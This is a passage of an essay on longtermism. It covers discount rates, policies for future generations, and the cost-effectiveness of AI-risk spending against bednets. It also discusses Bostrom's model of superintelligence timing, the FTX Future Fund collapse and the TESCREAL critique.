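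The same psychologists asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint, so the public seems undecided or divided about the central claim of the total view. Still, 78% called human extinction bad. People can believe that without thinking the main reason is the loss of future generations.

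A survey that confirms Parfit's guess makes it harder to describe his view as common sense. It cannot show whether he or the majority is right, because a moral claim can be true but unpopular.

### How economists weigh later lives

Economists have argued about future people for a century, usually by debating discount rates. Much of that debate concerns pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life in 500 years counts for about 1/145 of a life today, and a life in 1,000 years for about 1/21,000. At that rate, someone living 500 years ago could have treated 145 deaths today as no worse than one death in their own time.

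There is a less controversial reason to discount money. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar will do them less good. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, combines the two reasons:

discount rate = δ + ηg,

where δ is pure time preference, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. An economist can set δ at zero and still discount future money. With δ at zero, η at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 2%.

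The British economist Nicholas Stern used a central discount rate of 1.4% in his 2007 review of climate change, whereas William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, favoured about 4.5%. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's. Stern based his rate on ethics, while Nordhaus based his on the returns that people actually earn on investments.

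For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting. The 2014 survey asked which rates they would recommend for projects with effects over more than a century, and 180 economists gave a figure for pure time preference. Zero was the most common answer, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. About 38% chose a rate between zero and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected a claim by the UN's climate panel that experts broadly agree on a zero or near-zero rate.

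For longtermists, the difference between a discount rate of zero and one near zero is enormous. Suppose population and quality of life stay constant for a million years. At a rate of 0.1% a year, those million years are worth about as much as the next 1,000 years undiscounted. At the economists' median of 0.5%, they are worth about 200. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future population, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives in expectation. Discounting at 0.1% cuts this to 0.1 lives, four times as many as the same money saves when spent on bednets. Discounting at 0.5% cuts it to 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets save. Someone who accepts every other number in their calculation can therefore reject its conclusion by adopting a rate that many economists would consider modest.

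Philosophers are less willing than economists to discount future welfare. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. (Nature Climate Change published a version of the paper in 2023.) Of those who answered the question on pure time preference, 64% chose exactly zero, compared with 25% of the economists. But only 15 of the 29 philosophers who replied gave any numbers, so the 64% represents at most ten people. The two groups agreed much more closely on the overall discount rate, with 77% of the economists and all but one of the philosophers finding 2% acceptable.

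Supporters of a zero rate argue that a person's date of birth has no moral significance in itself. The Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, after whom the rule is named, called discounting welfare "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Several respondents gave the same reason, and some added that any positive rate eventually reduces the interests of distant generations to almost nothing. But a zero rate can require people now alive to make severe sacrifices for a long line of descendants. Some economists would also base the rate on how people actually weigh the present against the future.

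Others accepted a small positive discount rate because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. One economist suggested about 0.2%. Longtermists can accept such a rate because it reflects the probability of extinction rather than a lower value for later lives. But a constant annual risk of extinction shrinks the expected future just as a discount rate does, so their argument still depends on that risk falling.

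One philosopher defended giving more weight to "those nearer and dearer to us", but proposed a discount rate that falls to zero within a few generations. That resembles the partiality MacAskill allows, and it weakens the case for longtermism much less than a constant rate does. If the rate were 1% for a century and zero afterwards, every later life would count for a little over a third of a present one, so very large numbers of future people could still outweigh people alive today.

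### What governments have promised

Governments express a view about future people whenever they choose a discount rate. New York State raised its estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 by using a rate of 2% instead of 3%. In the first Trump administration's calculations, moving from 3% to 7% cut the figure by a factor of seven. Such a change can matter more to future generations than a declaration on their behalf, though few voters hear about it.

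Some governments have also made explicit commitments to future generations. The best known is the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which obliges Welsh public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act does not fix a time horizon, but under official guidance public bodies should look at least ten years ahead and preferably 25. An independent commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations, but cannot veto a decision. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The Act calls on them to balance short-term and long-term needs, and does not give the far future priority.

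The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024, covers everyone yet to be born. It therefore extends much further into the future than the Welsh law, but it is not legally binding. The European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness since December 2024, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. That combination suggests a concern with fairness between living generations as much as with the distant future.

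Such offices do not always last. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001, with authority to comment on bills, but let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations, then merged the post into a general human rights office in 2012. The popularity that Law, Gittle and colleagues found among Americans may help such proposals pass, but future people cannot vote to keep the institutions that represent them.

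Concern for distant generations is also much older than effective altruism. Under a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), a confederacy of Native American nations, leaders should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation to come, as part of the community's continuing responsibility to its descendants. At 25 years a generation, that is 175 years, far beyond the planning period in Wales. In 1996, a group including the writer Stewart Brand and the engineer Danny Hillis founded the Long Now Foundation in California. It encourages people to think in terms of 10,000 years and is building a clock meant to run that long. Neither approach requires adding up the welfare of all possible future people and comparing the total with the good a bednet does.

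## AI risk and the record of longtermist money

Longtermists usually rank advanced AI among the world's most urgent problems. Someone who gives no weight to people born centuries from now could agree, because most catastrophes bad enough to end humanity's future would also kill people alive today.

### Counting only the living

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, and that $1 billion would avert 1% of such catastrophes. If only the eight billion people now alive count, and a catastrophe would kill them all, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Greaves and MacAskill do not make this calculation themselves. Bednets, at $4,000 a life, are about three times as cost-effective. But if the risk is 1%, the low end of the range Greaves and MacAskill give for expert opinion, saving a life through AI safety costs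 $1,250. The two are equally cost-effective at a risk of about 0.3%.

The calculation overstates the case for AI safety in some ways. The catastrophes it counts include permanent dictatorships, which most people might survive, and a disaster in 2090 would come too late to kill most of today's adults. A bednet also tends to save a young child, who has more years to lose than the average person. So a donor who cares only about people alive today, and who thinks the risk is well below 1%, has good reason to prefer bednets.

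Governments in rich countries pay far more than $12,500 to save a life. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $11.8 million, based on what Americans will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this kind of cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing disasters, even if future generations do not matter.

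Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade if the risk is steady. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they assume, lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Even if they value each life at only $7 million and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

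The weakest part of this argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar that the measures could plausibly meet, but they don't show in detail how. They also allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a small share of the total, and most of the rest goes to pandemic defences. Still, that $10 billion would pass the same test if it cut the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000.

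A donor gets a different answer from the same numbers. Worldwide, the whole package would save five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think a better estimate of the reduction in risk is 0.5 percentage points, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life, still four times the cost of saving a life with bednets. A government can have good reason to pay this to protect its own citizens, but a donor can send the money wherever it saves the most lives.

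Neel Nanda wants effective altruists to leave longtermism out of their introductory pitches. In *Simplify EA Pitches to Holy Shit X-Risk*, a 2022 forum post, he argues that these pitches need only two claims: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda works full-time on AI risk, even though he doubts total utilitarianism, gives more weight to people now alive than to distant generations, and does not really consider himself a longtermist. In a comment on a later post, *We should say more than x-risk is high*, he called longtermism bad marketing for a cause that most people could support without it.

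Some readers thought Nanda's argument was incomplete. One pointed out that a large risk is a reason to act only if someone has a good plan for reducing it, and that many people in the field fear careless work will make things worse. Another said that longtermism might still be needed to show that AI is the most important problem rather than a very important one. Nanda replied that most such disagreements are really about facts. That is true for people who share his estimate of the risk, 10–20%. At 10%, on Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, reducing AI risk costs $125 per living person saved, and bednets would come first under hardly any moral theory. At 0.1%, the choice between bednets and reducing AI risk depends on whether future people count.

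In *The Precipice*, Ord gives further reasons to avoid an existential catastrophe. He argues that it would break faith with the past generations who built what we inherited, and that a civilization that runs the risk of one lacks prudence and patience. He adds that if humanity is alone in the universe, its loss might have cosmic significance. People can accept these reasons without believing that it is good to create happy people. But the reasons are not quantified, so a donor can accept them and think extinction especially bad without knowing how much malaria prevention to give up to avoid it.

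### How much to spend

Shulman and Thornley think strong longtermism goes too far. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations would pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It would build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilization, and it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would not put up with it for long. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for measures that pass a cost-benefit test. The test can count whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe.

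They also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. The best measures would pass the test anyway, and each additional measure would achieve less. For example, if safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, early detection removes only half as much risk as it would alone.

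This is plausible, but a gap small enough to be covered by "almost" can still matter a great deal. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future population, a remaining gap of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth ten billion lives. A strong longtermist who accepts the compromise must do so for one or both of the reasons Shulman and Thornley give, that voters would reject anything more and that she should respect their preferences.

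Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism depends on how little the world was spending on longtermist projects. In 2021 they wrote that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was the only major foundation to focus on AI risk, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on it. In a footnote they call neglectedness "crucial to the argument", and they are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world spent 10% of its income on the best longtermist projects. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, but the estimate they cite is for 2020.

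As spending on AI risk grows, the case for giving more would weaken most for people who count only the living. Suppose the most promising work is already funded, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good as Greaves and MacAskill assumed. On their most cautious population estimate, $100 would still save ten lives, 400 times as many as the same money spent on bednets. If only the living count, the cost of saving a life would rise from $12,500 to $125,000.

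### How long to wait

People who agree that AI could kill everyone may still disagree about whether to slow it down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now. His answer favours much shorter delays than his 2003 argument for utilitarians did.

He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he supposes, the average person has 40 years left. If it arrives safely and cures ageing, people could live for another 1,400 years on average. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

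(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk, but people die in the meantime. In the simplest model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. His more complicated models often favour moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before releasing it. He says none of this is a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving AI work into secret military programmes.

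Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, but a rough calculation shows how much they could change the answer. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and civilization has a million years ahead of it should all go well, the best delay is about 95 years, even if the years spent waiting are worth nothing. By then the risk is around 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of some other catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent, the best delay is about 29 years.

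Giving weight to the far future is therefore a reason for caution about AI, while caring only about the living can be a reason for haste. This counts against blaming longtermism for the race to build superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who imagined the president bombing Germany, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Ordinary concern for future generations falls between the two positions, since a person who cares about her unborn great-grandchildren has a reason to wait that Bostrom's model leaves out.

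### Beyond survival

Longtermists also disagree about whether preventing extinction should be their main aim. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought, argues that people should work on making the future very good as well as making sure that there is one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F,

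where S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is how good the future would be if we did, as a share of the best we could achieve.

Suppose civilization has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe (S) and, if it does, would achieve 10% of its potential (F). The future is then worth 8% of its potential. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, while making a surviving civilization as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. But MacAskill concedes in *Introducing Better Futures* that flourishing is probably harder to improve than survival, and he gives the two roughly equal priority.

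The argument depends on F being low. MacAskill's series *Better Futures* defends this by claiming that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, and that even a common-sense utopia would miss almost all of its potential. A parent who wants her descendants to live in peace and comfort would be delighted with such a utopia. She could accept every reason for preventing an AI catastrophe and still see no need to aim for something many times better. *Better Futures* makes longtermism less dependent on the risk of extinction, but also moves it further from the ordinary concern in the example of the hiker and the broken glass.

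### Musk, Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Longtermism attracted some very rich supporters in 2022. On 2 August, Elon Musk recommended William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter, writing "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy", as Daily Times reported in *Why Elon Musk recommends book What We Owe the Future*. The remark, which critics often quote, is weak evidence about either man. Musk had wanted to settle Mars for years before the book came out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy compared his conduct with the philosophy in *Is Elon Musk on Board With Effective Altruism* and found the record "choppy".

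Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had much closer ties to the movement. He met MacAskill in 2012, and MacAskill encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job in order to donate more. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could spend up to $1 billion. AI safety and catastrophic biological risk came first among its areas of interest, but its 38 project ideas also included alternative voting systems, a new university and support for films. Bankman-Fried gave a longtermist reason for the fund, writing that billions of people are alive today but trillions could live great lives if we leave a better world behind (Blockworks, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*).

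Philosophers who had developed longtermism helped run the fund. Beckstead and MacAskill signed the *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, which described the year's main objective as testing bold new ways of giving money away. The fund publicly disclosed roughly $130 million in grants.

FTX collapsed that November, after Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars of his customers' money. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence. The Future Fund's team resigned within days of the collapse. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and pointed to passages in which he and others had rejected the idea that good ends justify such means.

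Those passages exist, and they agree with the side-constraints in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, but they did not restrain the movement's most prominent donor. Torres had worried that powerful people would adopt the arithmetic and ignore the constraints. Bankman-Fried is the closest thing to a real example, though not a clear one, because nobody knows whether he would have behaved differently without longtermism. Traders with no interest in the distant future have also stolen from their customers, and MacAskill's advice to earn to give came five years before he proposed the word "longtermism". The collapse is better evidence about the judgment of the movement's leaders, who lent their reputations to a man they had failed to assess and let many projects depend on his money.

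In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda said in 2025 that he still identified with effective altruism, while others were calling themselves merely "adjacent" to it. He took FTX as a warning against doing evil for elaborate altruistic reasons, but thought it had nothing to do with whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good. He is right that a fraud cannot refute a moral claim, but it can affect how people ought to teach one. If talk of trillions of lives tempts some followers to excuse serious wrongs, even a convinced longtermist has reason to emphasize the moral limits on what people may do for the sake of the future.

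### TESCREAL and the Anthropic money

Torres has since extended this criticism to related movements. In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, treat longtermism as one part of a bundle they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence, and Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its utopian hopes drive the race to build artificial general intelligence.

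In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan grants that the label describes something real, since many people in Silicon Valley assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely decide how it goes. But people who share those assumptions can want opposite things. The Rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

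This is a good objection to treating TESCREAL as a single creed, but it does not settle the historical question. Gebru and Torres could be right about the shared history even if Brennan is right about the disagreements, because movements can share ancestors, donors and friends while disagreeing about what to do. A disreputable ancestor also would not make longtermism false, just as the mixed motives of early conservationists do not make it wrong to protect forests.

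Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. On this account, whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years. That may be largely true of the choice between those two problems, but it is less convincing as a general defence, since moral views can change the best delay in launching superintelligence from months to decades. Brennan defines longtermism as the belief that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The Torres passage that Brennan answers attacks a much stronger view, that the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people never born.

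By September 2026 Torres was writing mainly about money. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and predicts that it will receive billions of dollars when Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, sells shares to the public. Torres describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". In much of the essay, Torres accuses the movement's leaders of hypocrisy, writing that they praised Bankman-Fried's modest way of life while he lived in a $35 million penthouse, and that their umbrella organization bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. Torres also reports, citing a whistleblower at a public relations firm, that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*. These accusations are relevant to whether the people involved can be trusted with money.

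The prediction about Anthropic matters more to the case for funding AI safety. Billions of dollars in new donations would make the field much less neglected than it was in 2021, which would weaken the argument for giving it more. Such donations could also create a conflict of interest, because some of the people funding research into whether AI companies should slow down would owe their fortunes to one of those companies.
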